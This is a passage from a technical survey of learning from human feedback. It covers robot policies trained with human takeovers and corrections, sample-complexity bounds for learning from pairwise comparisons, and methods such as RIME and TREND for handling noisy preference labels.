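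The program labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", usually setting the threshold so that about 40% of the new data is positive. The model trains on all the data with these labels as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, the program always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that had this label in training. RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value network predicts.

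RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The espresso results used 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. The paper does not report training hours or intervention rates.

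It is also unclear how much the corrections contributed, because the researchers did not train the model both with and without them on the same task. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot improved its hourly output by 50% over two rounds without corrections. By then it was almost as fast as the expert operator, who found it hard to step in usefully.

### Robot results from 2026

Recent systems have reduced the amount of practice a large model needs. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the movements the model proposes. A supervisor marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the system stores takeovers together with the robot's own experience. The success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%, and training on the paper's four tasks took from minutes to a few hours.

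How the program stores a takeover can affect what the agent learns. The small network in RL Token receives the large model's proposed movement as an input, but for a takeover the program replaces that proposal with the person's movement. *BEE* (2026) points out that the network never receives a person's movement as an input once the robot works alone. BEE stores both the proposal and the person's movement, and learns the difference between them. On three physical tasks, it had the highest success rate and the lowest intervention rate of the methods tested.

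Wang and colleagues' 16-robot system, in which takeovers are optional, improved most on tasks that take three to five minutes, such as brewing tea, where accumulated errors harm copying most. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies larger fleets, of up to 96 robots, that improve a shared policy without additional expert actions.

### Poor and late corrections

Even skilled operators, who made up most of the people in these experiments, often give poor corrections. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people with teleoperation experience supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, and compared each person's actions with those of a fully trained policy. After a corrective action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times as many for ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers,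 the robot ended up further from the goal.

These figures depend on a learned estimate of the distance to the goal, but they give reason to doubt RECAP's rule that every correction is good. Physical Intelligence's own researchers acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that experts cannot guarantee consistent quality.

A correction can be reasonable but use a different technique from the policy's. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the policy has learned to grasp it from the right. A policy that copies both may reach for the middle and miss. Two operators who prefer different sides could cause the same problem, so it helps if operators agree on a technique before training. If the robot hesitates or fails at points where each operator succeeds, conflicting corrections are a likely cause.

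Taking control can disturb the robot. *ROVE* (2026) reports that this is a particular problem for humanoids with dexterous hands, because the operator's position may not match the robot's at takeover. ROVE therefore treats takeovers as data of mixed quality. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes an alternative called CR-DAgger, in which the operator adds small corrections while the robot's policy keeps running.

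The timing of a takeover also affects what the agent learns. In the Q-OIL study, people usually took over after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to a single bad action. The mistake that caused the trouble may have happened much earlier. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drifts off the road towards a tree. If the supervisor waits until just before the crash, the agent learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

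With equal amounts of training data, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 on a simulated humanoid when delays in intervening were short, 3,714 when they were average and 3,343 when they were long. A program decided when to intervene in this test, but people supervising a simulated car showed the same kind of delay. Some reacted too late, while others waited to see whether the car would recover.

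Zhu and colleagues address this by asking supervisors afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale. Their method treats a segment that led to a takeover as worse than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant of errors in the segment with the takeover. It fits a cost function to these pairs, much as other methods fit a reward model to comparisons. On a simulated motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs with this method, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger. Without extra unsupervised driving data, the method's rate was 50%. The method needed more than 2,200 takeovers.

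### Relying on rescue

An agent can learn that getting into trouble is harmless because someone always helps. Suppose the delivery robot gets stuck against a kerb, and a person drives it to the door in 20 steps. With a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.99, the stuck position appears to be worth about 0.82. The critic has been trained only on the person's actions there, so it may keep overestimating the position's value until the robot has tried to escape by itself and failed.

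Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training, because this inflates the agent's value estimates and can make learning unstable. They found that robots improved faster when the person made a specific correction and then let them continue alone.

Rewarding the agent for following corrections can make the problem worse. Q-OIL adds a bonus b to each step that a person controls, so that the agent explores what the person did. With a single critic, the bonus also raises the value of the states that led to the takeover, and the agent learns to return to them. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward r, and the other, which guides the policy, learns towards:

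r + b + γ × the task critic's value for the next state and action

The bonus therefore counts for the step where the person was in control but does not spread to earlier steps. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

On a physical two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 tests. A method that combined copying with reinforcement learning but had no bonus never succeeded. Q-OIL also needed fewer takeovers in training (17 compared with 36).

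### What a falling intervention rate means

The intervention rate falls when an agent needs less help, but also when the supervisor gets tired, looks away or starts to trust the agent too much. *Attune* (2026) describes remote operators who watch camera feeds from delivery robots for long periods, and notes that poor interfaces can overload them and misdirect their attention. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes in its simulations that human accuracy rises briefly and then falls as work accumulates. It does not measure this in robot supervisors, so the size of fatigue's effect on intervention rates is uncertain.

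The human intervention rate can also fall because a program has taken over some of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate agent to intervene alongside the person, but its rate includes only the steps that the person controls.

The success rate during training can be just as misleading, because it includes attempts that a person rescued. A better check is to run the agent regularly with nobody helping, except to prevent damage, and to count any emergency stop as a failure. The results can then help to explain the intervention rate:

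| Intervention rate | Success with a supervisor | Success alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | High | Rising | The agent is learning |
| Falling | Falling | Flat | The supervisor is missing failures |
| Flat | High | Low | The agent depends on rescue |

### When to use takeovers

Takeovers work best when the agent can already do most of the task and a person can reliably do the rest with the controls available. They are especially useful when the agent would rarely succeed by chance, as with the car dashboard, or when a failure could break something.

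Takeovers are a poor choice for movements that are too fast or complicated to control by hand. Luo and colleagues used recorded demonstrations for the Jenga task because correcting a whip in mid-swing was impractical, and Zhu and colleagues used a program to control their humanoid because it was too difficult for people to control. A person may still be able to recognise good behaviour in such cases. For example, the simulated robot learned to do a backflip from comparisons, without anyone steering it through one.

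Comparisons also suit qualities such as smoothness, which are easier to judge from a whole clip than to demonstrate in a brief correction. People can make comparisons whenever they have time, whereas a supervisor has to watch the robot throughout. Approval also requires someone to watch, but methods such as COACH can use approval from someone who cannot operate the robot.

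## How many comparisons a convergence guarantee requires

The number of comparisons in a convergence proof is much larger than the label counts in experiments, which apply to particular tasks, because it must be enough for every task that meets the proof's assumptions, including the hardest.

### The formal problem

In each of K rounds, the agent picks two policies and runs each for one episode of H steps. A person then says which of the two trajectories is better. The person's answers are partly random, but the probability of each answer depends only on the difference in true return, through an increasing function σ called the link function. In the Bradley–Terry model, σ is the logistic function. The agent is given σ but never observes rewards or returns.

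Most of the proofs also assume that each trajectory has d known features, such as its length, the number of kerbs it crosses and how late the parcel arrives, and that the true return is a weighted sum of these features. The agent has to estimate the d weights. Because routes share features, comparing two of them also provides information about routes the agent has never taken. In a tabular problem with S states and A actions, each state-action pair can be a separate feature, so d = SA.

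Some proofs bound the regret, while others bound the number of comparisons the agent needs to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible. All of them assume that the person's answers follow the link function exactly. If the answers depart from it systematically, the algorithm can rule out the true reward and the guarantee no longer applies.

### How the proofs work

Most of the algorithms are variations on the same procedure:

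1. Keep all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the labels so far.
2. Keep all the policies that could still be the best under one of those reward functions.
3. Run two of these policies and ask a person to compare the results.
4. Discard the reward functions that the new label makes too unlikely, and repeat.

Suppose the delivery robot is comparing route A, worth 3, with route B, worth 1. After four comparisons, three of which favour A, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in return runs from about −1.2 to 3.4. Route B could still be better, so the robot has to keep trying it. After 25 comparisons, 22 of which favour A, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. The robot can now drop route B, but it has accumulated a regret of 25.

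After k labels, the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√k. Any policy the algorithm has not eliminated is worse than the best policy by at most about that much, so the shortfall in round k is at most a constant times 1/√k. Summing 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√K over K rounds gives about 2√K, which is why regret bounds usually contain the square root of the number of rounds.

### Why large gaps in return are costly

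The constant in front of √K depends on how much a label reveals about the difference in return between two trajectories. When the difference is small, changing it slightly has a noticeable effect on how often the person prefers each trajectory. Once the difference is large, the person almost always picks the better trajectory, so increasing it further barely changes the answers.

| Difference in return | Probability of preferring the better trajectory | Slope of the logistic curve | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
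|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

Theorists define κ as 1 divided by the smallest slope that can occur. For the Bradley–Terry model with each step's reward between 0 and 1, Wu and Sun (2023) give κ = 2 + e^H + e^−H in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, where H is the number of steps. For 10 steps, κ is about 22,000, and each further step multiplies it by about 2.7.

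The number of labels in the table is proportional to κ because the variance of a single answer under the logistic model equals the slope. At a difference of 10, the answers barely vary, which partly makes up for how little each one reveals. A cruder calculation that treats every answer as no less noisy than a coin toss gives κ² instead, which is about 485 million for 10 steps. Some published bounds contain κ².

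The size of a reward difference matters when an agent has to weigh a chance of a very good outcome against a chance of a bad one, or when it judges two good policies by comparing each with the same poor one. In other cases, the agent may only need to learn which trajectory is better, and when the rewards differ by 10, one label is almost certain to show that.

### Optimistic algorithms

Pacchiano and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm, which judges each policy by the most favourable reward function that still fits the labels. From the policies that could still be best, it picks the two whose expected features differ most in the directions where the weights are still uncertain. If the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions, regret is of order κd√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. If the agent has to learn this too, the bound gains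 two terms, H²√(SAdK) and H^1.5 × S√(AdK).

No algorithm can improve on d√K in the worst case for linear rewards, so only the factor κ could be reduced much when the environment is known. The result also holds for features that are not sums over individual steps, such as whether the robot ever drove on the wrong side of the road. With such features, the best action may depend on what happened earlier in the episode.

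Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, dropped the requirements that the reward be linear and the link function known. They assume only that the true preference probabilities belong to a known class of functions. Their bound depends on the eluder dimension of that class, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which each outcome is still uncertain given the earlier ones. For linear preferences, the eluder dimension is about d, and their upper bound on regret exceeds their lower bound by a factor of only about √H.

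Their regret measures how often the person would prefer the best policy to the agent's, not how much return the agent loses. The person prefers route A to route B 88% of the time, so each trip by route B adds 0.38 to the regret, which is the excess of 0.88 over an even split. A trip by route C adds 0.45. If route A were worth 30, a trip by either route would add almost exactly 0.5, although the lost return would be 29 for route B and 30 for route C. Converting this kind of bound into a bound on return can bring back the exponential factor.

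Neither algorithm is practical, even for tabular problems. Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last step because the return is a sum of rewards for individual steps. The uncertainty about the difference between two policies is not such a sum, so the program would have to search over whole policies. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are about 10^60 ways to assign one action to each state.

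### Randomised exploration

The program can instead draw one plausible reward function at random and plan for it, which takes less computation because this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The drawn function overestimates the value of the agent's options often enough that the agent tries policies it knows little about. This technique is called Thompson sampling when the program draws from a Bayesian estimate of which reward functions are likely.

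Wu and Sun used randomisation to design the first algorithm that learns from comparisons with both guaranteed sublinear regret and a manageable running time. The algorithm adds random noise to the estimated reward weights and to the estimated values of future states, and compares each new policy with the one from the previous round. The proof covers linear Markov decision processes, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features.

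The leading term in the regret is d³H^2.5 × √(κ + B²) × √K, where B limits the size of the weights. In the example from the first section, with 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, an agent with a known reward had a useful guarantee after about 4,000 episodes. When the agent learns from comparisons, d is 400 and this bound stays above the largest possible regret for more than 10^22 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

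Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduced d³ to d^1.5, where d is the number of features. For 400 features, that is 8,000 instead of 64 million. Their proof does not restrict how the environment behaves, but it assumes a solver that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function.

| Source | Main assumptions | Regret after K rounds, ignoring logarithms | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
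| Pacchiano and colleagues | Linear return, known environment | κd√K | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear preferences with d₁ features, linear environment with d₂ | d₁√K + d₂√(HK), in preference probability | No |
| Wu and Sun | Linear reward and environment | d³H^2.5 × √(κ + B²) × √K | Yes |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear reward, reliable solver | √(κd³K) | Yes, if the solver is |

Low regret means the agent's policies were good on average, but the policy from the last round could still be poor. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore analysed a second version that ignores performance during training and explores as widely as it can. The policy it outputs falls short of the best by about √(κd³/K), so getting within ε of the best takes about κd³/ε² comparisons. With 10 features, differences in return of up to 5 and ε = 0.5, that is about 600,000 comparisons.

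Regret in the second version can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot could do a lot of damage while it explores. It is not known whether one algorithm can provide both guarantees.

### Asking less often

An algorithm doesn't have to ask about every pair of trajectories. Wu and Sun's program draws pairs of plausible reward functions and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in return between the two trajectories. It asks the person only if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold saves labels but increases regret. For a million rounds, leaving out constants and everything else except K, the trade-off is:

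| Regret | Comparisons | Average shortfall per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 31,600 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

Accepting ten times the regret reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 100. A known lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on K in the worst case.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reduced the number of labelling sessions. Their program collects pairs of trajectories until labelling them would add a set amount of information to the existing labels, then sends out a batch of questions. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of K. The program picks the most informative pairs first and stops when the chosen questions provide as much information as asking about every pair once. In an unfavourable problem, this selection may save no labels.

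### Turning comparisons into ordinary rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from comparisons with little modification. They put a program between the person and the learning algorithm:

1. The agent acts at random for one episode, and the program stores the result as a baseline.
2. When the learning algorithm needs the reward for a new trajectory, the program checks whether all the reward functions that fit the labels agree on how much better it is than the baseline.
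3. If they roughly agree, the program returns that difference as the reward without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, the program asks for the same comparison many times, converts the share of wins into a difference in return, and discards the reward functions that do not fit.

The learning algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards, which tabular algorithms generally do. It then needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, not on how long the agent interacts with the environment. Having people label every trajectory would require more labels as the agent's interaction increased. Learning the whole reward in advance would require exploring the environment first, which can be as hard as the original problem.

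For tabular problems, Wang and colleagues' program can use comparisons of single steps, in which case it needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² comparisons. In the 100-state example, κ is only about 5 because the rewards of two single steps differ by at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, coming within 1 of the best return then takes about 400,000 episodes and 400 million comparisons. At three seconds per comparison, that is nearly 40 years of nonstop labelling.

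Repeated comparisons of the same pair need independent answers, so in practice many different people would have to judge each pair. Wang and colleagues expect that adapting each learning algorithm individually would require fewer labels. For one algorithm, they reduce the growth in the number of labels from cubic to linear in the reward's dimension. For preferences that no reward function can explain, they reduce the problem to finding an equilibrium of a game.

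### When no number of comparisons is enough

The reduction needs a known link function whose slope never reaches zero. Wang and colleagues show that if either condition fails, there are tasks in which unlimited comparisons do not reveal the best action.

If the person always picks the better trajectory, the link function is a step that is flat on either side, so comparisons give only a ranking of the trajectories. Suppose a parcel can arrive early, on time or late, and the person always prefers an earlier delivery. The main road always gets the parcel there on time, while a side street gets it there early half the time and late half the time. Returns of 0.5 for early, 0 for on time and −1 for late fit every answer and give the side street an average return of −0.25, which is worse than the main road. Returns of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well, but they give the side street an average of +0.25,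 which is better than the main road. The ranking would be enough to choose between the routes if each one had only one possible outcome.

Even when people sometimes choose the worse outcome, the agent can interpret their answers only if it knows the link function. Suppose people prefer early to on time in 70% of comparisons, on time to late in 80% and early to late in 90.3%. With a logistic link, the returns are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link function, made of straight lines, fits the same percentages with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. If the side street makes the parcel early 61% of the time and late otherwise, it is slightly worse than the main road under the first set of returns and slightly better under the second. (The published proof has 61% and 39% the other way round, which makes the main road better in both cases.)

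The wrong choice loses very little in the second example, but it loses 0.25 on every delivery when the person always picks the better outcome.

### Estimating the gradient from comparisons

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use comparisons to improve the policy without fitting a reward function. In this method, d is the number of policy parameters. Each update has four steps:

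1. The program changes all the parameters slightly, by a distance μ in a random direction.
2. The original policy and the changed one each run N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. M people compare each pair. The program converts each share of votes into a difference in return and averages the results over all the pairs.
4. The program moves the parameters in the random direction, by an amount proportional to d/μ times the average difference. If the changed policy was worse, it moves them the opposite way.

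The proof allows any smooth policy and environments in which chance affects the outcome. After T updates, the expected squared size of the gradient is at most of order:

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^1.5/√N

The first term falls with more updates, the second with more people per pair and the third with more pairs. Making each term about ε takes roughly Hd/ε updates, d⁴/ε² people per pair and H²d³/ε² pairs. Multiplying these gives a total of roughly H³d⁸/ε⁵ comparisons. For a policy with 10 parameters, episodes of 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the total is about 10^16.

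The number is so large partly because the program multiplies the measured difference by d/μ. With d = 10 parameters and μ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 1 in the gradient. Zhang and Ying also treat the steepness of the inverse link function as a constant, although under the Bradley–Terry model it reaches about 22,000 for differences of up to 10.

The guarantee is also weaker than a regret bound, because it ensures only that a policy picked at random from those produced during training is close to a stationary point. In Zhang and Ying's numerical experiments, the method nevertheless outperformed DPO and a standard reward-model method in environments where chance affected the outcome.

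### Replacing the opponent as the agent improves

Wang and colleagues' program compares every trajectory with one the agent produced by acting at random, so the gap in value between the two widens as the agent improves. Suppose two policies are worth 9 and 10 and the baseline is worth 0. In 100,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about 12 and the second about 5. Against a baseline worth 9, the first would win half the time and the second 73% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough to tell them apart.

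*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to remove the exponential growth in the number of comparisons for language models that give a single reply to each prompt. In that setting, a reply does not affect the next prompt, so the proof does not cover agents that act over many steps.

SE-POPO works in stages. In each stage, people compare replies from the model in training with replies from a fixed opponent, and the algorithm favours replies that might beat the opponent. The trained model then becomes the opponent for the next stage. Comparisons with a weak opponent are enough to find a reply that is better than the opponent's by a constant amount, but not to identify the best reply. If rewards differ by at most R, about R stages produce an opponent close to the best. When a reply is at most 1 better than the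 opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in preference probability, so the exponential factor disappears.

The number of comparisons is then about dR⁷/ε², assuming that the preference probabilities are linear in d known features. R⁷ is better than e^R only for large gaps. At a gap of 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is about 22,000. The exponential overtakes R⁷ at a gap of about 21, and at a gap of 30 it is nearly 500 times larger.

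SE-POPO was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model supplying the labels. After three rounds, it won 73.3% of comparisons on prompts like those in training, compared with 73.0% for another exploring method and 72.4% for repeated DPO. The tests used a simplified version of the algorithm and did not vary the size of the reward gaps, so these small differences are weak evidence about the exponential growth in the number of comparisons required.

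In a separate, more informative test, the distribution of rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds when one of the two replies always came from the original model, but it continued to improve when both came from the latest model.

### From the proofs to neural networks

When the reward is linear and the link function is logistic, fitting the weights is a convex problem, so an optimizer can reliably find the best fit. A neural reward model also learns its own features, and training it has no such guarantee. General results like those based on the eluder dimension could in principle cover neural networks, but Zhang and Ying point out that most function approximators used in practice have high complexity, which makes the bounds large.

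The proofs and practice also differ in the solver. In their experiment, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method that lacks the guarantee their proof requires. The task was to balance a pole on a simulated cart, with labels from a scripted teacher. Over 10 runs, all three versions of their algorithm performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version that selected informative questions performed best and used far fewer labels. The researchers acknowledge that the method still needs testing on harder tasks and with real people.

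The theory still helps in deciding what people should compare. Wu and Sun recommend pairing a trajectory from the latest policy with one from an older policy, because two trajectories from the same policy become too similar as it converges. But a policy that is too old loses almost every comparison, so the older policy needs to be replaced as the agent improves.

Comparing short segments also limits the gap between returns. If each step's reward is between 0 and 0.1, the returns of two 1,000-step trajectories can differ by up to 100, which gives a κ of about 10^43. The returns of two 50-step segments can differ by at most 5, for a κ of about 150.

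## What random labelling errors do and how to limit them

The proofs in the previous section assume that people's answers follow the link function exactly, but people also press the wrong key, confuse the left clip with the right one or look away. In the simplest model of these slips, each label is reversed with the same probability e, whatever the two clips show. If e is below one half, these errors don't change which clip people choose more often, but they make each label less informative.

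### What reversed labels do to the estimate

Suppose a person would prefer the first segment with probability p. The recorded label favours the first segment if the person preferred it and did not slip, or preferred the second and did:

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If labellers prefer one option with probability p and each label is flipped at random with probability e, the distance from an even split shrinks from p − ½ to (1 − 2e)(p − ½). At e = ½ the labels carry no information about which option is preferred, and above ½ they favour the less preferred option on average.

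Errors also increase the number of labels needed to find out which segment is better. That number is proportional to the variance of a label divided by the square of the distance between ½ and the probability that the label favours the better segment. Errors at rate e multiply that distance by 1 − 2e. For a close pair, they leave the variance at about ¼, so they multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2e)².

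| Error rate | Labels that favour route A over route B | Labels needed for a close pair, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 73% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 65% | 6 |
| 40% | 58% | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 100 |

The increase is larger for clear pairs, because people's answers to them would hardly vary without errors. For routes A and B, an error rate of 30% multiplies the number by about 13, but the total is still lower than for a close pair.

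A program that ignores the errors will fit returns that are too close together. Suppose the error rate is 30% and the delivery robot's program collects the same number of labels for each pair of routes:

| Comparison | Preference without errors | Observed preference | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 88% | 65% | 63% |
| B with C | 73% | 59% | 57% |
| A with C | 95% | 68% | 70% |

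The fitted returns are about 0.85, 0.30 and 0 instead of 3, 1 and 0. The order is right, but the scale is less than a third of what it should be. The fit is not exact because the errors shrink large differences more than small ones.

This does not harm an agent that always takes the best route. But many reinforcement learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for choosing somewhat randomly, and its behavior then depends on the size of that bonus relative to the returns. An agent that picks routes with probability proportional to exp(return) would take route A 84% of the time under the true returns and 50% of the time under the fitted ones.

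These calculations also assume that errors average out. But people usually label each pair only once, and a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels. As Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) point out in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, a wrong label has the strongest effect when the reward model is most confident.

Small errors in the learned reward can add up over time. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the estimated value of an action is off by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an average error of 0.05 per step can become an average error of 5 in the estimated value.

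### Scripted teachers that make mistakes

Researchers cannot control how often people make mistakes, so they usually test methods with scripted teachers that make mistakes at a known rate. Most use the teachers from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. Cheng and colleagues describe five of them:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the segment with the higher total reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
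| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are low |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each segment |
| Mistake | Reverses the Oracle's label with probability e |

The Equal teacher treats two segments as tied when their total rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a segment of that length. If the policy earns 500 in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step segment, so two such segments tie when their totals differ by less than 2.5.

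B-Pref found that the Mistake teacher did the most damage, and that an error rate of only 10% could substantially reduce performance. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PEBBLE learned to press a button almost perfectly with each of the other four teachers. With the Mistake teacher, it succeeded 93% of the time at an error rate of 10% and 22% of the time at 20%.

The Mistake teacher probably harms training more than a person with the same error rate would, because it reverses obvious comparisons as often as close ones. People are more likely to get close comparisons wrong, where errors matter less.

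### Changing the loss

If the error rate e is known, the program can include it in the loss by replacing the predicted preference P with (1 − 2e)P + e. Christiano and colleagues did this, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so this means an error rate of 5%.

With enough labels, the corrected loss recovers the returns of 3, 1 and 0 in the example above. It also limits the influence of any one label: at an assumed error rate of 30%, no label can have a loss above 1.2, however confident the model is. But the correction does not restore the information lost to labelling errors, so ranking a close pair still takes about six times as many labels as it would without errors.

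Overestimating the error rate is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose the program assumes 30% when the true rate is 10%. About 86% of labels then favour route A over route C, but the corrected formula cannot predict more than 70%, so the fitted difference between their returns keeps growing. Underestimating the rate only leaves the fitted returns somewhat too close together.

Some losses can be used without knowing the error rate. Mean absolute error, |y − P|, never exceeds 1, so a wrong label has little effect on a confident model. But a model trained with it learns only how the options rank, not the size of the differences between them. If 65% of labels favour route A over route B, for example, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts A with certainty.

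The t-CE loss is a compromise between mean absolute error and cross-entropy. It keeps only the first few terms of the series (1 − P) + (1 − P)²/2 + (1 − P)³/3 + …, where P is the probability the model gives the recorded label. One term gives mean absolute error, and the full series gives cross-entropy. With four terms, the loss cannot exceed about 2.1.

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the targets, for example from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. This discourages very confident predictions, but a wrong label still pulls the estimate in the wrong direction.

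### RIME

RIME instead tries to find the wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a wrong label usually has a high loss. RIME is built on PEBBLE and repeats these steps at every update of the reward model:

1. The program calculates the cross-entropy loss of each label.
2. It keeps labels whose loss is below a lower threshold.
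3. It reverses labels whose loss is above 6.9, which means that the model gives them a probability of less than one in a thousand.
4. It leaves out the labels in between and trains the model on the rest.

The lower threshold is based on the highest loss among the labels used in the previous update. If the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 74%, it gives every reversed label at most 26%, so a threshold between the two separates them. In practice, the probabilities of correct and reversed labels overlap, especially when the agent reaches new situations. RIME therefore raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses, and reduces that multiple from 3 to 1 during training.

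On Button Press, a task in which a simulated robot arm presses a button, the threshold settled at a loss of 0.711. At that threshold, RIME kept only labels to which the model gave a probability of at least 49%, which are essentially the labels that matched the model's predictions. If the model has learned something false, RIME will discard the labels that could correct it.

Starting with a better reward model reduces this risk. RIME uses PEBBLE's exploration phase to train the reward model to predict the agent's exploration bonus. It then keeps the reward model, the policy and the value network, while PEBBLE keeps only the policy and resets the value network. As a result, RIME's performance drops less than PEBBLE's when training on human preferences begins.

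With 20,000 labels and an error rate of 30%, PEBBLE pressed the button in 22% of tests and RIME in 80%. Cheng and colleagues also added the alternative losses to PEBBLE, along with adaptive denoising training, which gradually increases the share of high-loss labels that it drops:

| Method at an error rate of 30% | Walking, two legs (return) | Walking, four legs (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammering (success) |
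|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| With adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Removing suspect labels worked better than changing the loss. RIME's lead over adaptive denoising is less certain on Button Press and four-legged walking, where results varied a lot between runs. Adaptive denoising had an unusual advantage because its maximum drop rate was 30%, equal to the true error rate. The comparison did not include a loss corrected for the known error rate.

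RIME's filter and better starting point were both important. On Button Press, its success rate fell from 80% to 65% without the better start, to 51% without label reversal and to 35% without the lower threshold. On two-legged walking, with only 1,000 labels, the filter without the better start was hardly better than PEBBLE.

### Whether more labels help

At an error rate of 30%, doubling the number of labels helped RIME much more than PEBBLE on Button Press:

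| Method | Success with 10,000 labels | Success with 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 18% | 22% |
| RIME | 39% | 80% |

PEBBLE's small gain is not surprising, since a close pair needs about six times as many labels at this error rate.

At higher error rates, extra labels barely helped RIME either. On two-legged walking with 40% errors, its return was 498 with 1,000 labels, 501 with 5,000 and 555 with 10,000. If the errors averaged out, ten times as many labels should have helped much more. A likely explanation is that RIME's filter fails. With 40% of labels reversed, the first reward model may be too inaccurate to identify them, and its mistakes then determine which labels the next model is trained on.

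### Three models that choose labels for each other

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) makes the selection less circular by training three reward models on each other's selections. Each model picks the 60% of labels in a batch on which its loss is lowest. The first passes its selection to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The models start with different weights and receive the labels in a different order, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

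Huang and colleagues also gave the agent one to three expert demonstrations, depending on the task. The agent imitated them before and throughout its training on preferences. Wrong labels cannot corrupt this part of its training.

PEBBLE failed completely on Button Press when 40% of the labels were wrong. Exchanging labels between models raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE with the same demonstration avoided total failure but did not perform well. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining label exchange with the demonstration, and comparing TREND's headline results with those of a method that uses no demonstrations would be misleading.

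On the hammering task, about 80% of the labels that TREND selected were correct, compared with 60% of all the labels. Halving the error rate from 40% to 20% reduces the number of labels needed for a close pair by a factor of nine, which more than makes up for discarding two labels in five. But the remaining wrong labels are no longer random, because they are the ones that fit a reward model's predictions. Training each model on labels selected by another model also worked better than training it on its own selection.

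Huang and colleagues suggest keeping a share of labels equal to the estimated share that are correct, so their default of 60% suits an error rate of 40%. Performance fell when they kept too many labels or too few.

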